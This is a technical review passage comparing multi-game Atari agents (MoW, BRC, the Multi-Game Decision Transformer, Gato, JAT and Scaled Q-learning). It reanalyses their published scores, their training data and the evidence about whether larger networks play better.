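In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from STORM, a specialist agent whose policy trains inside a transformer world model. They first trained a single STORM network on all the games, with a learned label for each game, but it failed to learn effectively. Its imagined screens were blurred or mixed games together, so the policy had little useful experience to learn from. Adding several image compressors did not solve the problem, which suggested that the games also needed separate ways of predicting what happens next.

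Mixture-of-World Models (MoW) separates much more of the network than ScaleZero does:

1. One of 12 image compressors turns the screen into a short code.
2. Three of 12 expert transformers process the recent codes and actions.
3. A shared transformer combines their results.
4. Small prediction networks give the next code, the reward and whether the game will end.

A single policy is then trained on all 26 games within these predictions, 16 steps at a time. Twelve value networks, each assigned to a group of games, evaluate its performance.

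The router chooses experts based on the game's label, not the current screen. Zhang and colleagues wanted each expert to train on whole sequences of play, because an expert trained only on scattered moments could not learn how a game unfolds. An additional training objective requires the model to identify the game from its internal state, which helps keep it from confusing one game with another.

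Zhang and colleagues also use the gradients to decide which games should share parts of the agent. The agent first plays at random, and the world model trains on this play for 5,000 updates. The researchers then compute a gradient for each game and group the games whose gradients are similar. Games in a group share an image compressor, prediction networks and a value network. Grouping games at random gave worse results. Because the gradients come from random play, games that look compatible at first may conflict later, when the agent reaches new parts of them.

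To stop games with large losses from dominating, MoW learns a weight for each game. With the best weight, a game whose average loss is L contributes

2 ÷ (1 + √(1 + 4 ÷ L))

to the total. A loss of 100 then contributes 0.99 and a loss of 0.1 contributes 0.27, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to less than fourfold. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to reduce gradient conflict. More precisely, it balances the lengths of the gradients and leaves their directions alone, which in the two-parameter example was enough to help both games.

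MoW trained on all 26 games together, with 100,000 interactions in each. Its headline result is a mean human-normalized score of 110.4%, but the median is 37.7%, and MoW beats the human tester in only eight games. Boxing and Krull, at roughly 660% and 580%, account for more than two-fifths of the total score across games. Without them, the mean would be about 68%.

Zhang and colleagues reran STORM as 26 specialists and got a mean of 114.3% and a median of 42.5%. MoW beat these specialists in 13 games, lost in 12 and tied in Freeway, where both scored zero. Averaging the middle 14 game scores, however, gives about 51% for MoW and 64% for STORM. MoW's wins are mostly in games where both score low or both score very high, and it falls well short of STORM in games with middling scores, such as Bank Heist, Breakout and Kangaroo.

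Sharing one network across games appears to lower performance even more when MoW is compared with STORM's originally published scores. MoW beats those scores in five games and falls short in 20. STORM's original mean and median are also higher, at 126.7% and 58.4%. But these two figures don't match the game scores that Zhang and colleagues list for the original STORM, which include a zero in Freeway and give a mean of about 122% and a median of about 43%.

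MoW's saved network takes up 972.5 megabytes, while the 26 STORM specialists together take up 1,977.5. If the files contain only parameters at four bytes each, MoW has about 243 million parameters and the specialists have about 494 million. With the same amount of play per game, MoW needs about half the storage but scores lower.

MoW's results improved as Zhang and colleagues raised the number of experts from 3 to 12, and adding image compressors also helped. This suggests that a larger generalist can make better use of a fixed budget. But the extra parameters also mean that fewer games share each part, so the gain may come from separation as much as from size. Removing the shared transformer hurt results only modestly, while removing the experts hurt them much more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Atari games having little structure in common. If so, a generalist has little to transfer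 between games, and the design helps mainly by avoiding interference.

### BRC

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRC, which trains one large value network on all the games, without experts or a world model. It relies on the network's size and a better-behaved loss to limit interference.

The Atari version builds on DrQ-ε, a Q-learning agent that trains on slightly altered copies of each screen. An enlarged residual network processes the screen, and normalisation keeps its outputs within a stable range. The network then attaches a *task embedding*, a list of 32 learned numbers that identifies the game, and estimates the value of each action. Games that require similar estimates can end up with similar embeddings. Apart from the embedding, all 26 games use the same parameters, including the output layers.

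BRC puts the games on a common scale by dividing each reward by the largest return so far in that game, then multiplying by 10. If the largest return is 500, a reward of 20 becomes 0.4. This keeps all returns between −10 and 10.

The network divides this range into 101 possible values, 0.2 apart, and predicts a probability for each. For a target of 3.1, it should put half of the probability on 3.0 and half on 3.2. The *cross-entropy loss* measures how far its prediction is from these target probabilities. For each possible value, the training signal is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which always lies between −1 and 1. With a squared error, a target that is 100 times further off produces a signal 100 times as large. The bounded signal makes it harder for a game with a few very wrong estimates to dominate training on the others.

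All the tests of these parts used simulated robots. On nine tasks with the same humanoid body, Nauman and colleagues tried every combination of the large network, the cross-entropy loss and the task embeddings. The large network accounted for more than 60% of the improvement. Larger networks also had conflicting gradients less often, and task embeddings worked better than separate output layers for each task. These results are encouraging, but the nine tasks share a body and physics, whereas Pong and Seaquest have little in common beyond their controls. Nauman and colleagues also found that tasks with the same body usually helped each other, while tasks with different bodies only sometimes did.

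On the 26 games of Atari 100k, the BRC generalist has a mean of 84.9%, and 26 BRC specialists have a mean of 66.7%. Of the three generalists, BRC is the only one with a clear lead over its own specialists. It also made far fewer updates. All the games run in parallel and the generalist makes two updates each time every game advances by one interaction, so it makes 200,000 in total. The specialists make 200,000 each, or 5.2 million. (The generalist's updates use batches four times as large.)

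Boxing accounts for about 80% of the generalist's lead in mean score. The generalist scored 45.1 in that game, while the specialist scored −0.1, no better than random play. Without Boxing, the mean would be about 73% for the generalist and 69% for the specialists. The specialists are ahead in 14 of the other games, including Bank Heist (960 points to 105), Kangaroo (3,644 to 1,184) and Qbert (4,781 to 1,955). The generalist has large leads in Gopher, Kung Fu Master and Road Runner.

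The specialist score for Ms Pacman is probably a misprint. It is identical to the Kung Fu Master score, 6,310.5, but the stated mean of 66.7% fits a Ms Pacman score of about 1,600. With that correction, the median is about 45% for the generalist and 33% for the specialists, but the average of the middle 14 games is 39% for the generalist and 41% for the specialists. Sharing one network across games seems to have reduced BRC's Atari scores little or not at all, but the evidence that it helped depends heavily on one game.

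Pu and colleagues left agents without a world model out of their comparison with ScaleZero because they expected such agents to learn almost nothing from so little play. BRC's result weakens that argument, because BRC has no world model and its mean score is more than twice ScaleZero's. However, sticky actions made ScaleZero's games somewhat harder.

### Why the generalists still trail the best specialists

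The table compares the three generalists with their own specialists and with the two strongest specialists. The last column is the average of the middle 14 game scores, which can be calculated only when every game's score is available. BRC's medians and middle averages use the corrected Ms Pacman score.

| Agent | Type | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Middle 14 games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleZero | generalist | 39 | 16 | not available |
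| UniZero | 26 specialists | 38 | 21 | not available |
| MoW | generalist | 110.4 | 37.7 | 51 |
| STORM, rerun | 26 specialists | 114.3 | 42.5 | 64 |
| BRC | generalist | 84.9 | 45 | 39 |
| BRC | 26 specialists | 66.7 | 33 | 41 |
| BBF | 26 specialists | 224.7 | 91.7 | 114 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 26 specialists | 242.8 | 128.6 | 130 |

Comparing a generalist with specialists trained by roughly the same method shows how sharing one network across games affects scores. All three generalists do fairly well on this comparison. BRC scores about the same as its specialists or slightly higher, ScaleZero matches its specialists' mean score but not their median, and MoW scores somewhat lower but uses a smaller network.

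Both generalists do much worse against BBF, mostly because they started from weaker methods. MoW outscores BBF in six of the 26 games, and BRC does so in four. On the middle 14 games, MoW trails BBF by 63 points, of which 50 are the gap between STORM and BBF and 13 are the gap between MoW and STORM. BRC trails BBF by 75 points, and about 2 of those come from sharing one network across games.

The weaker methods learn less from each interaction. BBF makes eight updates per interaction, BRC makes two, and UniZero makes one for every four interactions. BRC also lacks BBF's schedules for the discount and the length of the returns. The apparent benefit of training on other games may simply make up for a poor specialist. In Boxing, the BRC specialist learned nothing, but BBF scores 86 with the same 100,000 interactions, almost twice the BRC generalist's score.

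The obvious next experiment is to train BBF or EfficientZero V2 on all 26 games with one network. If sharing a network lowered BBF's score by the same fraction as it lowered STORM's, the generalist would reach about 90% on the middle games, far ahead of any of these three. But BBF's methods might not carry over well. A reset would disrupt all 26 games at once, and the network would have to relearn them together, probably recovering the easy games first.

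## Imitating recorded play with Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer

A generalist can also learn without playing. Researchers record games played by other agents and train one network to predict the recorded actions, much as a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Because the targets come from past games, they stay the same throughout training, unlike a Q-network's targets.

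Language models had improved steadily as they grew, and in 2022 two groups reported the same pattern for agents that play many Atari games. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a DeepMind network that plays Atari, captions images, chats and controls a robot arm. Lee and colleagues, at Google, introduced the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which plays only Atari. The claim that larger models play multi-game Atari better goes back to these two papers, but most of the evidence comes from the second, because Gato's size study mixes Atari with many other tasks.

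### A game as a sequence of tokens

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. Lee and colleagues turn each interaction of a recorded game into 39 tokens, in this order:

1. 36 image patches, which come from cutting the screen (84 × 84 grey pixels) into a 6 × 6 grid
2. the *return*, meaning the sum of all later rewards in that game, as a whole number from −20 to 100
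3. the action, one of 18
4. the reward, which is −1, 0 or +1

The network takes four interactions as input at a time, which amount to 156 tokens and about a quarter of a second of play. The sequence contains no label for the game, so the network has to identify it from the screen. Because rewards are clipped as in DQN, the return counts scoring events rather than points.

For the return, the action and the reward, the network gives a probability to every possible value. Its loss on one interaction is

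−log P(return) − log P(action) − log P(reward)

where each P is the probability it gave to the value in the recording. If it gave the recorded action a probability of 25%, that action adds 1.39 to the loss, and at 50% it would add 0.69. The image patches are input only. The network never has to predict the next screen, so it is not a world model.

The return comes before the action, so the network predicts the action partly from how well the rest of that game went. Suppose a beginner and a skilled player faced nearly the same screen in Seaquest. In the data, the beginner's action follows a low return and the skilled player's follows a high one. The network can therefore learn to associate each action with its return, and giving it a high return at play time should make it choose the skilled player's action. This method is called *return conditioning*.

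### Choosing a high but plausible return

The return isn't known until a game ends, so the network must be given a target return while it plays. In the original Decision Transformer, a single-game method from 2021, a person chose a target score for each game, and the program subtracted rewards from it as they came in. Choosing targets by hand is laborious for 41 games, and a bad target harms play, since the network has no example of what to do next if no recorded game reached that score.

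Lee and colleagues instead let the network predict the return and then shift the prediction upwards. They multiply the probability of each return R by

e^(κ × (R − R_low) ÷ (R_high − R_low))

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. R_low is −20 and R_high is 100, so the range is 120. The constant κ sets the strength of the shift, and they use κ = 10. A return that is 60 higher than another therefore gains a factor of e^(10 × 60 ÷ 120) = e⁵, or about 148.

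Here is an invented case in which the network considers a low return very likely:

| Return | Network's probability | Weight relative to a return of 10 | Probability after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 99% | 1 | 40% |
| 70 | 1% | 148 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 1,808 | 0.7% |

The agent will now usually aim for a return of 70, which is rare but does happen, and hardly ever for 100, to which the network assigns a probability close to zero. At every interaction, it draws a return from the new probabilities and then an action from the network's predictions for that return, leaving out the least likely options in both draws.

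Lee and colleagues apply the weighting only at play time, so the same trained network could play well or badly depending on κ. They also tried drawing 128 returns from the network and keeping the highest, which worked about equally well.

### The 4.1 billion interactions in the training data

The recordings come from DQN-Replay. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained five DQN agents on each of 60 games, for 200 million frames (50 million interactions) per agent, and saved every screen, action and reward. The dataset covers the full training of 300 agents, with 15 billion interactions in total.

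Lee and colleagues first chose 46 games in which DQN did much better than random play, and held five of them back to test learning on new games. This selection excludes games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN hardly scores and the recordings contain little to imitate. For the remaining 41 games, they used two runs each:

- 41 games × 2 runs × 50 checkpoints × 1 million interactions = 4.1 billion interactions
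- 4.1 billion interactions × 39 tokens ≈ 160 billion tokens

A checkpoint is a saved stage of the DQN agent's training, so the 50 checkpoints range from beginner to expert. *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Xu and Lee, 2022), a summary for a wider audience, puts the data at about 1 billion experiences, but the breakdown in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer paper gives 4.1 billion. At normal speed, 4.1 billion experiences would take almost nine years of continuous play.

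DQN specialists did all of that playing. They had to find out which actions earn points, while the generalist only had to learn from their recorded play. An agent can also learn more from the DQN-Replay recordings than DQN did. Agarwal and colleagues trained new single-game agents on the recordings alone, without using transformers, and their best method outscored the fully trained DQN in 49 of the 60 games.

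### What the 200-million-parameter agent scored

The largest Multi-Game Decision Transformer, with 200 million parameters, reached an interquartile mean (IQM) of 126% of the human score, compared with 101% for the recorded play it was trained on. It scored higher than the other generalist agents in the study but lower than agents trained on a single game.

To compare with plain imitation, Lee and colleagues trained the same transformer without the return tokens, so that it only predicted what the recorded player did next. The return-conditioned agent scored higher in 31 of the 41 games. It averaged 5,174 points in Seaquest against 1,176 for the imitator, and 291 against 186 in Breakout. This is probably because most of the recorded play is not expert play, and an agent that imitates all of it will often copy the mistakes.

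Lee and colleagues also tried return conditioning with a convolutional network in place of the transformer. This network scored lower than the transformer but higher than the same convolutional network trained with conservative Q-learning, an offline value-based method. Both the transformer and the training method therefore seem to contribute to the higher scores.

The C51 generalist, which learned by playing all the games itself, collected about 4 billion interactions. This is almost the same amount of play as in the recordings, so the two agents differ mainly in whose play they learned from and how they learned from it. C51 had a median of 68%, well below the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. At this scale, having specialists explore each game and then training one network on their recordings seems to work better. But C51 scored higher in 13 of the 41 games, including Bank Heist, where it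 scored 1,070 points and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer scored 5.

The generalist's lead over its training data, 126% to 101%, is harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues recorded the DQN games with sticky actions, but Lee and colleagues turned these off when testing their own agents, to make scores vary less between trials. This made the games easier for the generalist than for the DQN agents it learned from, which may explain some of the 25-point lead. The generalist probably did not get its higher score by replaying memorised games, because it samples its actions from the predicted probabilities. The comparison with plain imitation doesn't have this problem, since both agents were tested without sticky actions.

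### A second look at the released model

Lee and colleagues published their trained networks. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) retested the 200-million-parameter network on the 39 games that have a published human score, with 50 trials of each. They report an IQM of 135%, close to the original figure. The agent's average score beat the human score in 17 games and was worse than random play in five (Bank Heist, Gravitar, Time Pilot, Video Pinball and Wizard of Wor).

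Tatematsu and Wachi also found a weakness in how the agent picks its returns. R_high is 100 in every game, but in some games no recorded player came close to that. The weighting can still push the target up to between 60 and 100, a range missing from those games' training data. They replaced the exponential weight with one calculated from each game's recordings, which is the share of episodes with a given return that came from the last 10% of DQN's training. They also corrected the network's return predictions when these differed too much from the recorded returns. The IQM rose to 173% with no further training.

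That gain depends heavily on Krull, where the agent went from 102% of the human score to 635%. Lee and colleagues had already reported 8,686 points in Krull, or about 660%, with the old rule. The new rule may therefore have fixed a bad result in the second test rather than a weakness of the original agent. Averaging the middle 21 of the 39 printed game scores gives 99% for the old rule and 110% for the new one. If Krull had stayed at 102%, the new rule's average would be 97%.

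### How the score changes with model size

Lee and colleagues trained three sizes on the same recordings, for 10 million updates each:

| Parameters | Layers | IQM (%) | Training runs | Training time on 64 TPUv4 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 | lowest of the three (plotted without a number) | 1 | 1 day |
| 40 million | 6 | 95 | 5 | 2 days |
| 200 million | 10 | 126 | 1 | 8 days |

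The 200-million-parameter figure comes from one training run, while the 40-million-parameter network was trained five times, with a standard deviation of 5 points in IQM. The gap between the two sizes is 31 points, about six times that, so it is unlikely to be due to luck unless larger networks vary far more from run to run. Lee and colleagues also tuned the training settings on the 40-million-parameter network and reused them for the larger one, which if anything put the larger one at a disadvantage.

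So it is fairly safe to say that a larger network scored higher on these data. Xu and Lee also write that performance "increases predictably with larger model size" and appears not to have reached a ceiling. Three sizes, one of them without a printed score, are not much to base a prediction on. The largest network here is only 20 times the size of the smallest, whereas language-model researchers had checked their trends from a few million parameters to hundreds of billions.

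The result also depends on the training method. Plain imitation gained much less from size or levelled off, and conservative Q-learning did not improve at all with larger networks, probably because larger Q-networks fit their own faulty estimates more closely, as on Atari 100k. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer avoids this problem because it is trained to predict recorded returns and actions, which do not depend on the network's estimates.

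### Faster learning from the same recordings

Lee and colleagues also report that larger models train faster, though this does not mean that they need less play. In the two example games whose scores they plotted during training, the larger networks were ahead after the same number of updates, and so after the same number of tokens.

But this count measures tokens the network reads, and it can reread them without any new play. The full training goes over the whole dataset about 20 times. A network that reaches a given score after 2 million updates instead of 4 million saves computation but no environment interactions, because both results use the same 4.1 billion interactions, which the DQN agents had finished long before.

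Even the saving in computing is uncertain. The 200-million-parameter network takes four times as long per update as the 40-million-parameter one on the same hardware, so when the smaller network finishes its two days of training, the larger one has made only a quarter as many updates. To be ahead by then, it has to learn more than four times as much per update.

Lee and colleagues measured the score S(P, N) at three parameter counts P and one number of interactions per game N, 100 million. They could have varied N by training each model size on only the first million interactions of every DQN run, then on the first 5 million, and so on.

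It matters that these would be the *first* interactions, because a random 1% of the recordings would include skilled play from the end of each run, and a DQN agent needs tens of millions of interactions to become that skilled. A large network might do well with such a sample, but producing it would have taken as much play as producing the full set of recordings.

### Expert play alone or play of every standard

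Lee and colleagues tested whether their 40-million-parameter networks would play better if beginners' play were left out of the training data. For each game, they kept only the top 10% of episodes by return and trained both the return-conditioned agent and the plain imitator on this expert set.

Training only on expert play improved the imitator, but the return-conditioned agent did better with the full data, and it then also beat the imitator trained on experts. Lee and colleagues conclude that a large and diverse set of mostly non-expert play helps, perhaps because poor play exposes the agent to more varied situations and to the results of bad decisions.

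The experiment can't quite establish this, because the expert set is much smaller than the full set as well as containing better play. The return-conditioned agent may have needed more varied play, or simply more data. Training on a random 10% of all episodes would have separated the two explanations. With a dataset like DQN-Replay, it still makes sense to train a return-conditioned agent on all the episodes, and to filter out poor play before training an agent that isn't conditioned on return.

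### Gato's Atari data and prompts

Reed and colleagues took the second course. For each Atari game, they trained a specialist Muesli agent for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes during training. They found it effective to keep only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return, defined as the best average the agent sustained over a long stretch of training. Gato's main Atari set has 63,400 episodes from 51 games, or about 1,240 per game, which is 6% of what they recorded.

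The 200 million steps are probably frames, as is usual in Atari, and would then equal 50 million interactions per game. If they are decisions by the agent, the total is 200 million interactions per game. In both cases, Gato's training data omits most of the play used to train its teachers.

Gato turns everything into tokens, including text, pictures, button presses and the joint movements of robots. Its loss counts only text and actions:

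loss = −(sum of log P(token) over all text and action tokens)

Gato has no return tokens, so it simply imitates its training data and relies on the filter to remove poor play. It also has no task labels, so Reed and colleagues indicate the task with a *prompt*, a piece of a recorded episode placed before the current game. During training, a quarter of the sequences begin with a piece of another episode by the same agent on the same task. During testing, the prompt comes from a successful demonstration, by default its first 1,024 tokens.

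The prompt adds a little more expert play to the data used for each game. It seems to help Gato identify the task more than learn it. Gato's context holds only 1,024 tokens, and a single screen can use more than a hundred, so the demonstration may cover just a few interactions. In early tests on new environments, prompting did not help much.

### What Gato's results say about size

Reed and colleagues trained Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same number of tokens, the larger networks scored clearly higher. But this score is an average over all the control domains, including robot simulations, mazes and instruction-following puzzles. The team expressed each task's score as a percentage of the expert's, averaged the tasks within each domain, and then averaged the domains. Atari is a small part of that average, so its scores could have stayed flat or fallen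 without changing the overall trend.

Gato's most direct evidence that larger models need less data comes from a simulated robot block-stacking task. The larger versions of Gato generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, although the 364-million-parameter version got worse after training on a single demonstration. This is weak evidence about Atari, where the games look and behave very differently from one another.

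On Atari, the full Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 games and averaged 30.9% of the Muesli expert's score. This is not a human-normalised score, and because Muesli is far better than a person in many games, 30.9% of its score can still be more than a human gets. Reed and colleagues then trained another network with the same 1.18 billion parameters on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 of the 51 games. The Muesli agents had not beaten the human in the other seven either.

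"A Generalist Agent" calls its second network, trained only on Atari, a specialist, but the network plays 51 games with one set of weights, so this report counts it as a generalist. It outscored the human in every game where the training data contained better-than-human play, and in no others, which shows how much an imitator depends on the quality of the play it copies.

Reed and colleagues take the gap between 23 and 44 games as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. Plausibly, a network that also has to chat and control robots has less capacity left for Atari. But Gato and the Atari-only network are the same size and differ only in their training data, so the gap could also come from interference between Atari and the other tasks, or from less training on Atari. Only 9.5% of Gato's training was on the 51 games. That is still about 50 billion tokens, or 40 passes through the Atari data,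 but an Atari-only network trained for the same number of updates would make over 400 passes. Showing that size closes the gap would require training a larger Gato on the full mixture.

The sixfold difference in parameters may not be the only reason for the gap between the 44 games and the 17 in which the Multi-Game Decision Transformer beat the human. The models also differ in the agents whose play they imitated, and Muesli is a much stronger player than DQN. The two papers don't use quite the same games either.

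### Open versions and later work

DeepMind did not publish Gato's weights or data. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built an open counterpart called JAT, which they describe in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*. JAT has less than a sixth of Gato's parameters and trained for nine days on eight GPUs. It handles text, images, robot simulations and Atari with one set of weights. Like Gato, it learns by plain imitation, and it doesn't need a prompt to recognise the task.

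On 57 Atari games, JAT reached 14.1% of its experts' score and 37.6% of the human score, and it beat the human score in 21 games. Its mean over the games was 31.1% of the experts' score, close to Gato's 30.9%. Gallouédec and colleagues warn against concluding much from this similarity, so it is weak evidence that Gato's extra parameters did nothing for its Atari play. The two agents imitated different experts, and 31% of a weak expert's score is easier to reach than 31% of a strong one's. In Asterix, JAT's expert averaged about 3,700 points, while the best agents have scored close to a million.

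Plain imitation worked much better for JAT in some games than in others. In Boxing it scored 90 points against the expert's 98, but in Breakout it scored 9 against 703. A probable reason is that small errors in Breakout have large consequences. An imitator that moves the paddle slightly late soon faces a screen that the expert rarely saw, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer scored 291 in Breakout after training on 100 million interactions of good and bad play, 200 times as much as JAT had.

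JAT's data included only about 500,000 interactions per game, five times the Atari 100k budget. But Gallouédec and colleagues first trained a separate expert on each game for 2 billion steps. Training the expert therefore took about 1,000 interactions for every recorded one if those steps are frames, or about 4,000 if they are decisions.

JAT also predicts the next observation, which Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer do not. In a test on six tasks, giving this prediction a very small weight in the loss raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's, while a large weight lowered it. Only two of the six tasks were Atari games (Freeway and Pong), and the rest involved simulated robots.

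Neither of these follow-ups retested the size claim. Tatematsu and Wachi used a network that was already trained, and Gallouédec and colleagues report a single size. The evidence that larger imitators do better on more Atari games therefore still comes mostly from the three networks from 2022. Kim varied size on Atari in 2026, but with world models, whose prediction error did not fall steadily as they grew.

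## Learning many games from mediocre recorded play

A plain imitator such as Gato needs recordings of good play. Return conditioning helps an agent pick out the better episodes, but another agent must first play them, and DQN needed tens of millions of interactions per game to become that good. If a generalist could learn to play well from recordings of poor play, much of that earlier play would be unnecessary.

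Q-learning can do this in principle, because it can combine the good parts of different episodes. But the first attempts on many games at once went badly, and larger networks did not help.

### Joining two flawed episodes

Take an invented game with two rooms, and two recorded episodes:

- Episode 1: the player climbs a ladder out of the first room and earns 5 points, then jumps into a pit in the second room and earns nothing. Total: 5.
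- Episode 2: the player swings out of the first room on a rope and earns nothing, then opens a door in the second room and earns 10 points. Total: 10.

The best play is to take the ladder and then the door, which scores 15 points, but neither player did that. An agent that imitates both episodes equally will average 7.5 points. The highest return recorded from the first room is 10, and it followed taking the rope. A return-conditioned agent that aims for that return will therefore take the rope and finish with 10 points.

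Q-learning values each action separately. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

- Q(second room, door) = 10
- Q(second room, jump) = 0
- Q(first room, ladder) = 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14
- Q(first room, rope) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The ladder is worth 14 even though episode 1 ended badly, because the calculation uses the best action in the second room rather than the one that player chose. The agent therefore climbs the ladder and opens the door. Researchers call this *stitching*, and it works here because both episodes pass through the same room. Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so stitching depends on the network giving similar values to similar screens.

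### The conservative Q-learning objective

Suppose the player could also crouch in the second room, but nobody in the recordings did. The network still gives crouching a value, which is a guess. If the guess is 12, crouching looks better than the door, and the ladder's value rises to 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8. An agent that plays live would crouch, earn nothing and lower its estimate, but an offline agent cannot test the guess. With up to 18 actions per screen, most values are guesses of this kind, and Q-learning always picks the highest value.

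Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to discourage this. Their method minimises

α × [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + TD error

averaged over the recorded moments. Here s is the situation, a_rec is the action in the recording, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The *TD error* (temporal-difference error) is the ordinary Q-learning loss. It measures how far Q(s, a_rec) is from the recorded reward plus γ times the highest Q-value for the next screen.

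The part in square brackets is the penalty. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is close to the largest Q-value, so minimising it pushes down whichever action currently looks best. Subtracting Q(s, a_rec) pushes the recorded action up. With values of 10 for the door, 0 for the jump and 12 for crouching, the penalty in episode 2 is

log(e¹⁰ + e⁰ + e¹²) − 10 ≈ 2.13

If the value of crouching fell to 6, the penalty would be only 0.02. The penalty therefore has little effect once the recorded action's value is clearly higher than those of the alternatives.

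The penalty is also the loss of a plain imitator that picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp Q. Conservative Q-learning is in effect a mixture of imitation and Q-learning, with α setting the proportions. If α is too small, the agent trusts its guesses. If it is too large, the agent copies the recorded players, including their mistakes. (In episode 1, the penalty pushes up the value of jumping into the pit, and the TD error has to hold it down.)

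Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the agent is very unlikely to overestimate how well its own policy will do, although it can still overestimate the value of single actions. They also trained specialists on a random 1% of the DQN-Replay data. These scored 61 points in Breakout and 14,012 in Qbert, compared with 11 and 384 for the best earlier method. With 10% of the data the lead was smaller, and an earlier method did better in Seaquest and Asterix.

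The estimates can also become too pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this pessimism by using longer stretches of recorded rewards in the targets, but they tested it on D4RL, a benchmark of mostly simulated-robot tasks.

### Were the networks at fault?

Lee and colleagues trained conservative Q-learning on their 41 games using networks of about 5 million to 120 million parameters, and performance did not improve with size. They attributed this to temporal-difference learning, which they considered less stable in larger networks. Versions closer to pure Q-learning performed even worse.

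Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues replied later that year in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2022). Their agent, Scaled Q-learning, also uses the conservative objective, but its score rose as the network grew. They attributed the earlier result largely to the type of network, since Lee and colleagues had used IMPALA-style convolutional networks. Return-conditioned agents built on IMPALA networks also got worse as they grew. Those agents train on recorded returns and actions, not on their own estimates, so unstable targets can't be the whole explanation.

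This is a good argument, but the comparison behind it changes more than the network. The IMPALA scores come from Lee and colleagues, who gave the conservative penalty a weight of 1, while Scaled Q-learning uses 0.05. A penalty 20 times as strong makes the agent closer to a plain imitator, and plain imitation also gained little from larger models. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues report that their preliminary runs with IMPALA networks agreed with the earlier results, which makes the explanation more plausible. A fair test would train both types of network at several sizes with the same penalty weight.

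### The three changes in Scaled Q-learning

The first change was to use ResNets, residual networks from image recognition. The number in a name such as ResNet-101 is the number of layers. A standard ResNet averages its final features over the whole image. This works for recognising a cat anywhere in a photo, but it loses the position of the ball in Breakout. Scaled Q-learning instead multiplies the features at each position by learned weights and keeps the positions separate. Without these weights, the median score on 40 games fell from 98.9% of the human score to 54.9%.

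The second change was to predict *categorical returns*, as C51 does, with the cross-entropy loss in place of a squared error. The 51 possible returns lie between −20 and 20. The median scores on 40 games were:

| Network | Squared error (%) | Categorical returns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.1 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 59.5 | 98.9 |

The larger network added 18 points with squared error and 45 with categorical returns, so the choice of loss affects how much a larger network helps. The squared-error version already put the games' rewards on a common scale, so differences in reward scale probably don't fully explain the gap.

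Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit came from predicting the whole spread of returns or just from treating prediction as a choice between categories. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues gave evidence for the second explanation in *Stop Regressing* (2024). Their loss converts a single target value into categories without modelling the spread of returns. They trained networks through live play on 63 variants of Asteroids at once. Networks larger than ResNet-18 kept improving with this loss, but with squared error their scores fell after 1.3 billion frames. However, variants of one game have far more in common than 40 different games do.

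The third change was to normalise the features. Just before its output layers, the network summarises the screen as a list of 1,024 numbers. Scaled Q-learning divides this list by its length, so that (3, 4) would become (0.6, 0.8), which stops the features from growing during training. On six games, this raised the median from 50.9% to 78.0% for ResNet-34, from 73.9% to 83.5% for ResNet-50 and from 80.4% to 98.0% for ResNet-101. The smallest network gained most, and larger networks did better even without normalisation, so it seems to help at every size rather than to be the reason larger networks do better.

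The conservative penalty remained essential. Without it, the interquartile mean (IQM) on 40 games fell from 114.1% to 13.5%, and the agent played many games worse than random. On six games, the IQM fell only from 223.4% to 188.3%.

All 40 games share the image-processing layers and most of the rest of the network, but each game has its own output layer.

### Mediocre recordings and good ones

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained on two sets of recordings from the same 40 games. The mediocre set contains the first 20% of a DQN training run in each game, or 10 million interactions per game. What they call the near-optimal set contains the whole run, or 50 million interactions per game, so it includes the agent's early, unskilled play.

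| Recordings | Total interactions | IQM of the recorded play (%) | Scaled Q-learning, 80 million parameters (%) | Decision transformer, 200 million parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% of each run | 400 million | 51 | 77.8 | 30.6 |
| Whole run | 2 billion | 93.5 | 114.1 | 111.8 |

The mediocre set is more useful for judging data efficiency because producing it took only 10 million interactions per game. That is still 100 times the Atari 100k budget.

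Each score comes from a single training run, so the 2.3-point gap on the full recordings is too small to show a real difference. Scaled Q-learning's 47-point lead on the mediocre recordings is much harder to attribute to chance, and it achieved that lead with fewer than half as many parameters.

The decision transformer also has a different type of network, so we can't tell from this comparison alone whether Q-learning was responsible. A better comparison is with the plain imitator that Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained on the same mediocre recordings with the same ResNet design. The middle 20 of its 40 game scores average about 12%, while the same calculation for Scaled Q-learning gives 77%, close to the published 77.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the training objective.

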